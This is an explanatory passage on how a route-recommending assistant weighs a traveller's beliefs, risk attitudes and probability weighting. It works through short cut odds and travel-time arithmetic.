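Telling the traveller the odds is usually better than betting on one of the three explanations, because it takes little effort and does no harm under any of them. If the traveller then switches to the short cut, they were probably avoiding it because of a false belief. If they don't switch, either they didn't believe what they were told or they have another reason to avoid the short cut.

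### Whose beliefs should an assistant use?

An assistant needs to know what the traveller believes to understand their choices, but it should normally choose a road using the most accurate beliefs available. The Lunar Lander assistant worked this way.

The traveller's beliefs may be more accurate than the assistant's. Suppose the assistant's figure of one in ten is an average over the year, but blocks are twice as common as that during school terms, when this traveller drives. The traveller's estimate of one in five is then right, and "correcting" it would make their journeys longer. When the two disagree about the odds, the assistant therefore has reason to find out what each of them knows before deciding who is mistaken.

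The traveller's beliefs, true or false, also matter when the plan depends on what the traveller does next. Suppose slow traffic appears on the short cut on three mornings in ten, including every morning with a real block. A traveller who expects the worst turns back each time, and the whole trip then takes 55 minutes. The short cut now averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 55 = 30.5 minutes, so the main road is better for this traveller until the belief changes. Worry matters too. If driving the short cut in fear of a block is as bad as five extra minutes, sending the traveller that way does more harm than good, even though the fear is unfounded.

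Unlike a belief, an attitude to risk can't be checked for error, because there is no true utility curve to compare it with. When the assistant corrects a false belief, it helps the traveller get more of what they already want. But if it ignores their dislike of long journeys on the grounds that the short cut is faster on average, it replaces their preferences with its own.

Probability weighting is harder to classify. A traveller who knows the odds but gives extra weight to the chance that the short cut is blocked may be making a mistake they would want to correct, or may be allowing for how much they would regret getting stuck. The assistant could point out that taking the short cut every working day would save about 15 hours a year, and ask whether they still prefer the main road. If they do, the assistant has some reason to treat the extra weight as a preference and accept their choice.
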